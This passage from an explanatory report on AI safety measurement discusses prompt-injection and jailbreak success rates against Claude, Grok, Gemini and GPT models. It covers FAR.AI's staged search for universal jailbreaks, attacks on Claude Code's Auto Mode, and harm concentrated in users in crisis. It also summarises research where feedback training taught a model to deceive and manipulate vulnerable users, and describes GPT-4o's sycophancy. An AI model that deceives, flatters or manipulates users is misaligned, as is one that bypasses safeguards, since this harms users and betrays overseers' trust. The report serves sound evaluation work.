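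A fixed list of attacks also can't adapt to the model. Gray Swan therefore has an automated attacker, Shade, that improves with practice. In the coding tests, Shade trained on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then made 200 attempts in each of the same scenarios against newer ones. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives results for both versions, without safeguards specific to prompt injection.

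| Model | Earlier attacker: attempts | Earlier attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 91% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 57% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 31 of 40 | 87% | 40 of 40 |

The "attempts" columns average over attempts and scenarios. The "scenarios" columns take the best of 200 attempts and then average over scenarios. Both depend on the attacker as well as the model. Opus 5 went from 2.7% to 91% on the same scenarios because the attacker got better, and it changed places with Fable 5.1 in the ranking.

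The earlier attacker's successes against Opus 5 were also spread very unevenly across scenarios. With a 2.7% chance of success on every attempt, 200 attempts would have broken more than 99% of the scenarios, but they broke 27 of 40. Against the stronger attacker, Anthropic's extra safeguards cut the share of successful attempts on Opus 5 from 91% to 18%, but all 40 scenarios were still broken at least once. The safeguards would therefore help a great deal against an attacker with one or two attempts but hardly at all against one with 200.

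When a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. With the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came from those requests rather than the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, but the classifier decided which requests Fable 5.1 saw, so we can't tell how it would have handled the blocked ones. The relevant figure for users is 57%, because they get the combined system.

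Anthropic calls the stronger attacker's threat model highly permissive, because a real attacker usually can't practise on the exact task an agent will do. The high rates best describe an attacker who can practise this way, such as someone who knows which open-source project a company's agent works on.

Older results show that testing in a single environment can be misleading. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 prompt injection attempts in a coding environment failed. On a system with a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt, so some scenarios must have been very hard to break and others very easy.

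Resistance to prompt injection is also weak evidence of resistance to other attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But it refused users' malicious requests in agent settings less often than any other model in the comparison.

### What an attempt costs the attacker

Two attacks can differ greatly in cost even with the same number of tries. Suppose attack X costs one cent per try and succeeds 0.5% of the time, while attack Y costs a dollar per try and succeeds 30% of the time. Attack Y's one-shot ASR is 60 times higher. But a dollar buys 100 tries of attack X, and if the tries are independent, there is a 39% chance that at least one succeeds. Attack X therefore has the higher ASR on a one-dollar budget.

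Failed tries can be costly too, because they may expose the attacker. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure gets the attacker banned with probability d. The attacker goes on until one of these happens, so the chance of succeeding first is

p / (p + d × (1 − p))

An attacker who has a 1% chance of success on each try and is never banned will eventually succeed. If one failure in twenty leads to a ban, the chance of ever succeeding falls to 17%. Developers can therefore reduce the risk without changing the model's one-shot ASR, but the benefit disappears if a banned attacker can easily open another account.

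Some attackers spread their tries over many targets instead of repeating them on one. Anthropic points out that a single malicious email could reach a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. The one-shot ASR is the right starting point for this kind of attack. At 0.1%, an email sent to a thousand inboxes would compromise one agent on average. But if the agents all use the same model, they will tend to react alike, so most emails could compromise no agents while an occasional one compromises hundreds.

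Expert time is another measure of how difficult an attack is. In the comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another, the experts could learn from each failure. A price per try leaves out that learning. But expert hours depend on who the experts are and what they already know.

### Universal jailbreaks

A best-of-k ASR of 100% doesn't mean that anyone has a universal jailbreak, because each request might need a different attack. The Matched and Master-key systems differed in this way. The difference matters most for attackers with large projects. Someone planning a complicated crime may need answers to dozens of questions, and if each answer takes a new search for an attack, the work and the risk of detection grow with every question, whereas an attacker with a universal jailbreak only has to search once.

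In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI measured how easy it is to find a universal attack on four leading models. The tests covered five domains, with 72 harmful requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counted as universal for a model if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one domain.

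The team built attacks by combining known building blocks. It generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. Running all of them on every request would have cost too much, so the team worked in stages:

1. Try every attack on eight requests per domain, and keep those that succeed on at least half.
2. Try the remaining attacks on 24 other requests, again keeping those that succeed on at least half.
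3. Try the survivors on all 72 requests and apply the 75% threshold.

The first stage loses few good attacks. An attack that succeeds on exactly 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of eight.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
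| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It is a statistical lower bound for an attacker who searches at random with FAR.AI's tools, and it applies only if there is a universal jailbreak to find. The test can establish only a bound because it doesn't rule out universal jailbreaks. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 random attacks is a universal jailbreak, up to 0.3% of all possible combinations could still be universal. There are more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be more than 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

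On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's, so an attacker with the expert's knowledge would usually need only one or two tries to find one. The expert did not tailor the attacks to any particular model, which suggests that the expert's figures could have been higher.

Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers. These are often powerful but more complicated and expensive. An adaptive attacker might break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than $14,000, or might fail after spending far more. The test supports a comparison between models under one kind of search. The gap between the models is too large for details of the cost estimate to matter, and the ranking stayed the same when the team tried other ways of estimating cost.

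The automated judge probably makes the counts too low. On 600 outputs that people had also labelled, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes. If these rates applied equally to every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests for its expected score to reach 75%. The 385 attacks on Grok 4.5 probably did not all do that well, and the judge presumably misses fewer successes when an attack draws out full and detailed answers. The labelled sample contained a higher share of successes than the full test, so the error rates may not carry over. Still, some attacks that worked on 80% or 90% of requests may have scored below the 75% threshold.

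The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates one result. It says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that drew out harmful information in every domain. The full report counts an attack toward that figure if it passes the threshold in at least one domain, and most attacks from the random search did not work across many domains. Finding an attack on Grok 4.5 for the cyber domain cost an estimated $24.

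FAR.AI's most important point is that an attacker refused by one model can try another, so society's protection depends on the weakest model within reach. For an attacker who can use any of the four models and will accept any domain, the cost is $58, however well the other models are defended. Averaging the four costs would be meaningless here. The weakest model sets the level of protection only if it is capable enough to be useful to the attacker. A model that is easy to jailbreak but gives poor advice on biology adds little danger, and the ASR alone doesn't measure the quality of the advice.

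A single developer can't fix this by improving its own model. A government that wants to keep certain help from people who would misuse it needs a minimum standard for every sufficiently capable model. A developer's own safety claim can reasonably cover only the help its model adds.

### The test of Claude Code's Auto Mode

In August 2026, Anthropic made Auto Mode the default for most subscribers to its coding agent, Claude Code. Users had previously approved the agent's actions one at a time. In Auto Mode, a classifier checks the actions and blocks those that look dangerous, while other detectors scan incoming material for planted instructions.

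Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers prepared 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Auto Mode, and the same was true of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

The zero supports different limits for different questions. All of the limits below have 95% confidence.

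| Question | Independent observations | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| How often do the attacks succeed, on average over these 72 scenarios? | 720 runs | 0.4% |
| How often does the attack succeed in one particular scenario? | 10 runs | 26% |
| What share of new scenarios of the same kind would break within ten runs? | 72 scenarios | 4% |
| How often would an attack designed for Auto Mode succeed? | None | No limit |

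The third limit is ten times as high as the first because repeated runs of one scenario give little information about other scenarios. Suppose 4% of such scenarios always broke and the rest never did. A random selection of 72 would include none of those that break about 5% of the time, and running each of those 72 a thousand times would then not reveal the problem. To lower the third limit, the testers would need more scenarios. The limit also assumes that the 72 resemble a random sample of whatever population the reader has in mind.

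The test provides little evidence about what Auto Mode itself contributes, because the newest Claude models already resisted nearly all of these attacks without its protections. Their average ASR with the protections switched off was 0.09%, which would be about two successes in 2,160 runs if the average covers the same three models. Even if Auto Mode had made no difference, there would have been a 14% chance of no successes in 2,160 independent runs.

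The testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adjust them to get past Auto Mode or the newer models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, 5.83% of the same attacks succeeded in a comparable automatic mode and 19.03% succeeded with full access. So the attacks can work on other systems, and Claude did better on this set. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of its automatic mode, which could change the result.

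Less than two weeks after the change of default began, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in Auto Mode. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main attack succeeded in three of five runs, and that two versions of another attack succeeded in three of five and four of five. Rehberger warned that the samples were small. The 95% interval for three successes in five runs is about 15% to 95%, but even its lower end is more than 30 times the 0.4% limit from the commissioned test.

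The two results are compatible because the commissioned test averaged over attacks prepared before Auto Mode was involved, while Rehberger chose his attack after studying Auto Mode. His runs show that a determined attacker had a good chance of succeeding against the version he tested. They don't estimate how often a typical user will meet a successful attack, because that also depends on how many people use such attacks and whom they target. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Rehberger argues that users should rely on isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and controlling its network access.

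Anthropic's other tests of Auto Mode had already produced rates well above zero. In one, the classifier let through 11% of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, while human testers in the same study let through 86%. In another, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote synthetic attacks to find the classifier's weak points. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The 7% may be slightly too low because it includes attacks that Anthropic had seen while making the changes. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version had missed 12% of that set, the new one would miss about 8%.

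In September, Anthropic again reported no successes against Opus 5 with Auto Mode, in 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts each. Those attacks also came from tests against Opus 4.7. The extra scenarios can tighten the limit in the third row of the table, which covers new scenarios of the same kind, but not the limit in the last row. For that row, testers would have to sample attackers instead of scenarios. If 20 independent experts each had a week to break the current version of Auto Mode and all failed, the upper limit on the share of similar experts who would succeed within a week would be about 14%.

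## Users: harm concentrated in a small group

Most people who get a harmful answer weren't trying to attack the model, and some of them are far more vulnerable than others. How much weight testers give each person can determine which of two models looks safer. Suppose the same 1,000 people try two models, E and F, and together have 10,000 conversations with each model.

| Group | People | Conversations | Harmful, model E | Harmful, model F |
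|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 80 | 8,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Casual users | 900 | 1,800 | 2% | 0.5% |
| People in crisis | 20 | 200 | 4% | 20% |

Testers can report the harm rate across all conversations, the average of the 1,000 users' individual rates, or the rate for the group that fares worst.

| Summary | Model E | Model F | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over conversations | 0.52% | 1.29% | E |
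| Average over users | 1.89% | 0.93% | F |
| Worst case over groups | 4% | 20% | E |

Heavy users are 8% of the people but have 80% of the conversations, so they have 80% of the weight in the average over conversations. Casual users have 90% of the weight in the average over users. People in crisis have 2% of the weight in either average. If the models swapped their failure rates for people in crisis, so that model E failed 20% of the time and model F 4%, model E would still have the lower average over conversations and model F the lower average over users. The swap would change only which model does better in the worst case over groups.

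The average over conversations is still the right figure for predicting the total number of harmful answers. Neither average gives the share of people who receive at least one, because that also depends on how often each person uses the model. If conversations are independent, that share is about 5% for model E and 8% for model F.

### Estimates of how many users are in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates by user and by message, which differ by a factor of three to seven.

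| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the second row, the figure for users counts only explicit signs, while the one for messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

One conversation is enough to count a person in the first column, however many ordinary messages they also send. If people with signs of psychosis or mania send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows such signs.

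The Decoder calculates in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two rows. OpenAI warns that the estimates are rough and the categories overlap. Detection errors could matter too, since wrongly flagging just 0.05% of users would account for most of the 0.07% figure.

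These estimates don't show how many people got a bad answer. OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and its automated graders scored the updated model as 91% compliant, up from 77%. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to go badly, so the remaining 9% can't be applied to the 1.2 million people. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* makes the same point about its tests for emotional reliance and mental health. For real traffic, OpenAI estimates that answers falling short of its policy on suicide and self-harm became 65% less common, but it doesn't give the rate before or after.

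Long conversations are another concern, since people who rely on a chatbot may talk to it for hours. OpenAI reports "over 95% reliability" on a set of long conversations chosen for their difficulty, but doesn't say whether this is the share of replies or of whole conversations. If it were the share of replies and each had an independent 5% chance of failing, 64% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one failure.

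The best recent figures on this group come from an August 2026 evaluation by the research organisation Transluce. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 users in crisis and 77 versions of models from several developers. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but they would still help with creative writing when details suggested it was about the user's own suicide.

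These rates are averages within a vulnerable group, so millions of conversations about recipes and homework don't dilute them. Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult edge cases, so these aren't rates for real people in crisis. It also tested the older models through the developer interface, whose safeguards may have differed from those in the consumer apps.

Testing a single group can reveal problems that a general test would miss. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media found failures in five areas after extensive testing. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a failure that affects only a small share of ChatGPT's users but could be very serious for them.

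### Training on users' approval

Developers can also create this kind of concentrated harm by accident if they train a model to please its average user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, another language model generated each user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings. The conversations covered four settings, which were therapy-like conversations, travel and other bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions.

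At first, harmful behaviour could raise every simulated user's ratings. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and violence in the therapy setting and lying about failed bookings.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users, as few as 2%, reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The background descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while those of the other users suggested that they were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable 2% and to treat everyone else appropriately. The model still learned to do this when the descriptions didn't call the vulnerable users gullible.

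A simple calculation shows why training led there. Let a user give 1 point for the kind of answer they like and 0 otherwise.

| Behaviour | Average points per user |
|---|---|
| Safe answers for everyone | 0.98 |
| Harmful answers for everyone | 0.02 |
| Harmful answers only for the vulnerable 2% | 1.00 |

The third row has the highest average approval, so training to maximise that average favours it whenever the model can distinguish the two kinds of user.

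After training with 2% vulnerable users, the model scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. Benchmark prompts don't contain the personal details that trigger the behaviour, so a larger benchmark of the same kind wouldn't have detected it either. A random sample of the simulated users would have included some vulnerable ones, but even if the model had harmed all of them, the average rate of harm would have been only about 2%.

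Williams and colleagues found no reliable fix. Mixing in ordinary safety training data had little effect on harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the total, though it improved benchmark scores. Filtering out bad conversations with another model often helped, but in the booking setting the model learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them. The main limitation is that all the users were simulated, so the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but not how often real users' ratings would cause it.

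A related problem affected real users in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

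Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and so did its A/B tests, which tracked aggregate measures such as ratings and usage among a small number of people trying the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days after the rollout was complete. It later said the launch was "the wrong call". In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

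OpenAI's account doesn't show that the harm was concentrated in a small group, but an A/B test would have been unlikely to detect such a concentration. If 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, a test of 10,000 users would include only about seven such people. Even if none of the seven were harmed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harm in that group would be about 35%.

Splitting the ratings by group would not have been enough either, because a user whose delusion the model affirms may well give the response a thumbs-up. The testers would have needed to change what they measured as well as how they averaged it. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B tests look good.

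### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average over all the training data with a worst case over groups. The developer chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise

max over g of [average loss of θ on group g]

where g runs over a list of groups. The method keeps a weight for each group and trains on the weighted loss. As training goes on, it repeatedly multiplies each weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's loss, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Groups with high losses therefore count for more and more.

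In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested group DRO on telling blond hair from dark in celebrity photos. Blond men were the smallest of the four groups, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos. With early stopping, accuracy on the worst group was 25.0% with ordinary training and 88.3% with group DRO, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.8%. Ordinary training without early stopping reached 41.1% on the worst group, so a fairer estimate of the gain is 47 percentage points.

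Group DRO without early stopping also reached only 41.1%. By then both models had learned the training photos almost perfectly, so every group's training loss was near zero and group DRO had no worst group left to favour. Good performance on the worst group in the training data therefore doesn't guarantee good performance on new people from the same groups.

The method can also favour the wrong group. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) applied it to speech recognition for languages with only a few hours of training recordings each. In one set of languages, Spanish had longer recordings, which raised its loss and therefore its weight, although it was among the languages the system transcribed best. The paper's version of the method compares batches of similar length and slows the growth of weights that are already large. It cut the error rate for the worst language by up to 47.1%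 and the average error rate by up to 32.9%. These results show only that a shared system can transcribe some languages much worse than others. They do not measure how often a chatbot gives harmful answers in those languages.

Later versions of group DRO also try to prevent one group from dominating training. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) penalizes unequal group weights. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines group DRO with statistics that limit the influence of outliers, since a few unusual examples can otherwise determine the worst case.

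The corresponding method for chatbots is max-min training from human feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that this model rates highly. A single reward model averages over people who disagree. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on the choices of two simulated groups with different tastes. It predicted the second group's choices with 70.4% accuracy when the groups were the same size, but with 42% accuracy, which is worse than guessing, when the first group was ten times larger.

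Chakraborty and colleagues instead train a separate reward model for each group and choose the chatbot's behaviour π to maximise

min over u of [average reward of π for group u] − β × [distance of π from the original model]

where β controls how far the chatbot may drift. At each step, the method finds the group with the lowest reward and trains the chatbot to do better for that group. The table shows how often GPT-4, as judge, preferred the trained chatbot's answers to the original's.

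| Training | Majority's tastes | Minority's tastes |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 10:1 majority | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The comparison used only 50 prompts, so each figure is uncertain by roughly 14 percentage points. However, max-min training also did better for the minority in two other pairs of groups. The reward here measures taste, not safety. To protect a group from harm, developers would need a reward that measures harm to that group, for the same reason thumbs-up ratings are not enough.

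*MPO* (2025) argues that max-min training is unstable and that its extra reward models take a lot of computation. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, add that focusing only on the worst-off group throws away what the chatbot could learn from the others. Their method gives every group some weight, with more for those that have done badly so far. It improved the worst group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging.

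In one of their tests, a small Llama model had to rank survey answers as different groups of Americans would. Pure max-min training scored 0.294 for the worst group and 0.434 on average, while their method scored 0.285 for the worst group and 0.499 on average. In most of the other tests, their method did better even for the worst group. *TriAlign* (2026) makes a similar compromise by adding the logarithms of the groups' scores, so that raising a score from 0.3 to 0.4 counts for more than twice as much as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9.

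All these methods are designed to find one way of behaving that suits everyone. A chatbot that has information about its users can answer them differently, which removes some of the conflict between groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use such information to give every group on a list its own guarantee, even when the groups overlap. They compare each group's average satisfaction with what it would get from the best fixed mix of answers for that group. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the best fixed mix for the worst group would have been 8% better than their method and 28% better than a method that ignored groups. Their method relies on adapting answers to the user, the same ability that let the model in the experiment by Williams and colleagues harm particular users based on their personal details.

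### Choosing groups, noisy scores and refusals

A developer can protect only the groups it has listed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation example, and that these labels are often unavailable. People in crisis seldom say so, and many users would object to a company recording their mental health. Listing every combination of traits is also difficult, because ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 possible groups.

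Three methods partly address the problems of dividing users into groups. Chakraborty and colleagues sort people by the choices they make, so they don't need labels, but they still have to decide how many groups to look for. The method from Brodkey and colleagues is practical with many groups because the amount of data it needs grows only with the logarithm of their number. Testers can also do without groups by using CVaR over users, for example the average harm to the worst-off 1% of people. They then need enough conversations per person to distinguish those who are badly off from those who were unlucky.

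Scores for small groups are also noisy, so reporting the lowest of many makes a model look worse than it is. If a model answers safely 95% of the time for each of 20 groups, and testers sample the same number of independent conversations from each group, the lowest score will usually be below 95%.

| Conversations per group | True score of every group | Lowest score, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 90.6% |
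| 1,000 | 95% | 93.7% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 94.6% |

When 20 groups of users are equally safe and testers sample 100 conversations from each, the worst-scoring group can appear to have nearly twice the true failure rate. Testers who divide users into more groups, or sample fewer conversations from each, will report a lower safety score for the same model. Worst-group scores from different tests are therefore comparable only if the tests use a similar number of groups and sample a similar number of conversations from each.

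As with the reworded queries, a fresh test removes the bias if it uses new conversations from the group that scored worst. But testers might still have picked the wrong group. Suppose one group has a true failure rate of 10% and the other 19 each have 5%. With 100 conversations per group, the 10% group would have the highest measured rate outright only about half the time.

Noise affects training too. In one of the image tests by Sagawa and colleagues, accuracy on new images was 15.4 percentage points lower than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. They therefore add a term to each group's loss that is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, which gives small groups more weight in training. More data is the surest remedy, but it can require sampling many more people. In the guarantee from Brodkey and colleagues, the number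 of people needed is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population. With random sampling, a guarantee for a group that makes up 0.15% of users takes about 670 times as many people as one for the whole population.

Protecting one group can also harm other users, most obviously through refusals. Suppose a product has a million weekly users and 1,500 of them show signs of suicidal planning. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 1,350 people correctly and nearly 10,000 by mistake. If the model only adds a helpline number to its answer, those mistakes do little harm. If it refuses to discuss the subject, about seven people lose help for every one correctly flagged, and the refusal may leave even that person worse off. How to weigh these losses against the protection is partly a moral question, as the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi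 showed. Testers can see the trade-off only if they report each group's rate of unnecessary refusals next to its rate of harmful answers.

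## Environments and training runs: methods from reinforcement learning

An agent's safety also depends on where it works. A travel agent might book correctly on nine websites and pay twice on the tenth, because that site shows an error message after taking the money. Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied such differences for decades, mostly with robots and games. In their terms, a policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action from what it has observed. The return is the total reward the agent collects in one episode. The environment is everything that determines what follows an action, which for a robot includes the friction of the floor.

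Suppose a developer tries two policies, Bold and Steady, in ten environments. Bold's average return is 10 in each of nine environments and −50 in the tenth, while Steady's is 3 in all ten. Higher returns are better, so CVaR here averages the lowest returns.

| Summary over the ten environments | Bold | Steady | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4 | 3 | Bold |
| Worst case | −50 | 3 | Steady |
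| CVaR, worst 20% | −20 | 3 | Steady |

If the bad environment comes up with probability q, Bold's average is 10 − 60q, which drops below Steady's 3 once q passes 11.7%. The developer's list gives q as 10%, so a choice based on the average would reverse if that figure were slightly too low. Steady has the higher CVaR for any worst fraction up to about 86%.

Each of these returns is an average over many episodes in one environment, so Steady's worst case of 3 doesn't rule out an occasional episode that ends at −50.

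### Five objectives for training

J(π, e) is the average return of policy π in environment e. Five well-known methods differ mainly in how they combine these averages. The last column assumes that Bold and Steady are the only policies available.

| Method | Objective | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Maximise the average over e of J(π, e) | Bold |
| Robust Markov decision process | Maximise the minimum over e of J(π, e) | Steady |
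| EPOpt, worst 20% | Maximise the average of J(π, e) over the worst 20% of environments | Steady |
| Percentile criterion, 90% | Maximise y, where J(π, e) ≥ y in at least 90% of environments | Bold |
| Minimax regret | Minimise the maximum over e of [best possible return in e − J(π, e)] | Steady |

In domain randomisation, the developer randomly changes simulator settings, such as the lighting or the weight of an object, before each episode and trains on the resulting returns. This is simple and works well when the real environment resembles a typical simulated one. But a setting that comes up once in 10,000 episodes barely affects the average return, so training is unlikely to fix a failure there.

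EPOpt, which Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues introduced in 2016, concentrates on the difficult settings. Each round of training works like this:

1. Draw a batch of environments from a distribution over the simulator's settings.
2. Run the current policy for one episode in each.
3. Rank the episodes by return and keep only the worst fraction, such as 10%.
4. Update the policy on those episodes alone.

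The third step ranks single episodes, so an unlucky episode in an easy environment can take the place of a typical episode in a hard one. In practice, EPOpt therefore computes its CVaR over environments and chance together. EPOpt also discards most of the data, and a policy that can't yet do the task learns little from its worst attempts, so Rajeswaran and colleagues start with ordinary average training.

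The percentile criterion comes from Delage and Mannor (2010), who considered a developer with too little data to know the environment's transition probabilities. The developer has a distribution over what those probabilities might be and wants a return that the policy will reach with, say, 90% confidence. That return is a quantile, so Bold scores 10 at the 90% level and would still score 10 if its return in the tenth environment were −5,000 instead of −50. At the 95% level, Bold would score −50 and Steady would score higher.

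A policy's regret in an environment is how much less it earns than the best policy for that environment. Bold's regret is 0 in nine environments and 53 in the tenth, where it earns −50 and Steady earns 3. Steady's regret is 7 in the first nine and 0 in the tenth. Minimax regret selects the policy with the lowest maximum regret, which is Steady, with 7 compared to Bold's 53.

Minimax regret can give a different answer from the ordinary worst case when no policy can do well in one of the environments. Suppose there is an eleventh environment in which a power cut ruins everything, and Bold gets −60 and Steady −61. The ordinary worst case now favours Bold by one point, because the power cut sets both minimums and Bold's earlier −50 no longer affects the comparison. The highest regrets are still 53 for Bold and 7 for Steady, so minimax regret still favours Steady.

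Regret is hard to measure because nobody knows the best possible return in a complicated environment. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) estimate that return by training a second agent alongside the first, while a third system designs environments where the second agent does well and the first does badly. If both agents miss the same solution, the estimated regret will be zero even when the true regret is large.

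Minimax regret can help prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. Suppose an agent should learn to fetch cheese in a maze, and the cheese lies in the top corner in all but one of 10,000 training mazes. A policy that always runs to the top corner succeeds 99.99% of the time, so training for average performance can gain at most 0.01 percentage points by correcting it. In the remaining maze, its regret is as high as it can be. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy pursuing the wrong goal in this way can come close to the best average performance but not to minimax regret. In the paper's grid-world experiments, domain randomisation produced such policies. Regret-based training resisted them better, though it didn't always find the minimax regret policy.

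### Rectangularity

A Markov decision process describes an environment by its states, the actions available in each, the rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The robust version replaces each set of probabilities with a range and assumes that an adversary picks the worst values in it. The standard way to solve it is to calculate, for every state s, the value V(s) that the agent can guarantee from there:

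V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ × min over p in P(s, a) of (average of V(next state) under p)]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, γ is a factor that discounts later rewards, and P(s, a) is the set of transition probabilities that the developer considers possible. The formula for each state contains its own minimum, so the adversary can choose transition probabilities separately in each state. This property is called rectangularity because the set of all the adversary's options is a product of separate sets, as a rectangle is the product of two intervals.

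Rectangularity makes the calculation feasible, but it often lets the adversary combine conditions that couldn't occur together. Suppose, for example, that a delivery robot has to cross ten junctions. Its map is wrong at exactly one of them, and the developer doesn't know which. The chance of an accident is 2% at the junction where the map is wrong and 0.1% at each of the others. A detour that avoids all ten has a 5% chance of an accident.

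| Route | Adversary's power | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Ten junctions | One wrong map, as in reality | 1 − 0.98 × 0.999^9 = 2.9% |
| Ten junctions | A wrong map at every junction | 1 − 0.98^10 = 18% |
| Detour | None | 5% |

With a rectangular model, which uses the 18%, the robot takes the detour, which is more dangerous than the direct route could ever be. The error grows with the number of steps, so it matters most for agents on long tasks.

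Dropping rectangularity altogether isn't practical, since Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) showed that the general problem is computationally intractable. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012), Mannor, Mebel and Xu compromise by letting the environment depart from its expected behaviour only a limited number of times, and they give workable algorithms for that case. With a limit of one, their assumption would fit the delivery robot exactly.

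The rectangular assumption is sometimes realistic. If an agent reads ten web pages, a model in which all ten are hostile is about right when an attacker can post comments on all of them, but too pessimistic when the attacker controls only one.

### Constraints on average, with high probability and in every episode

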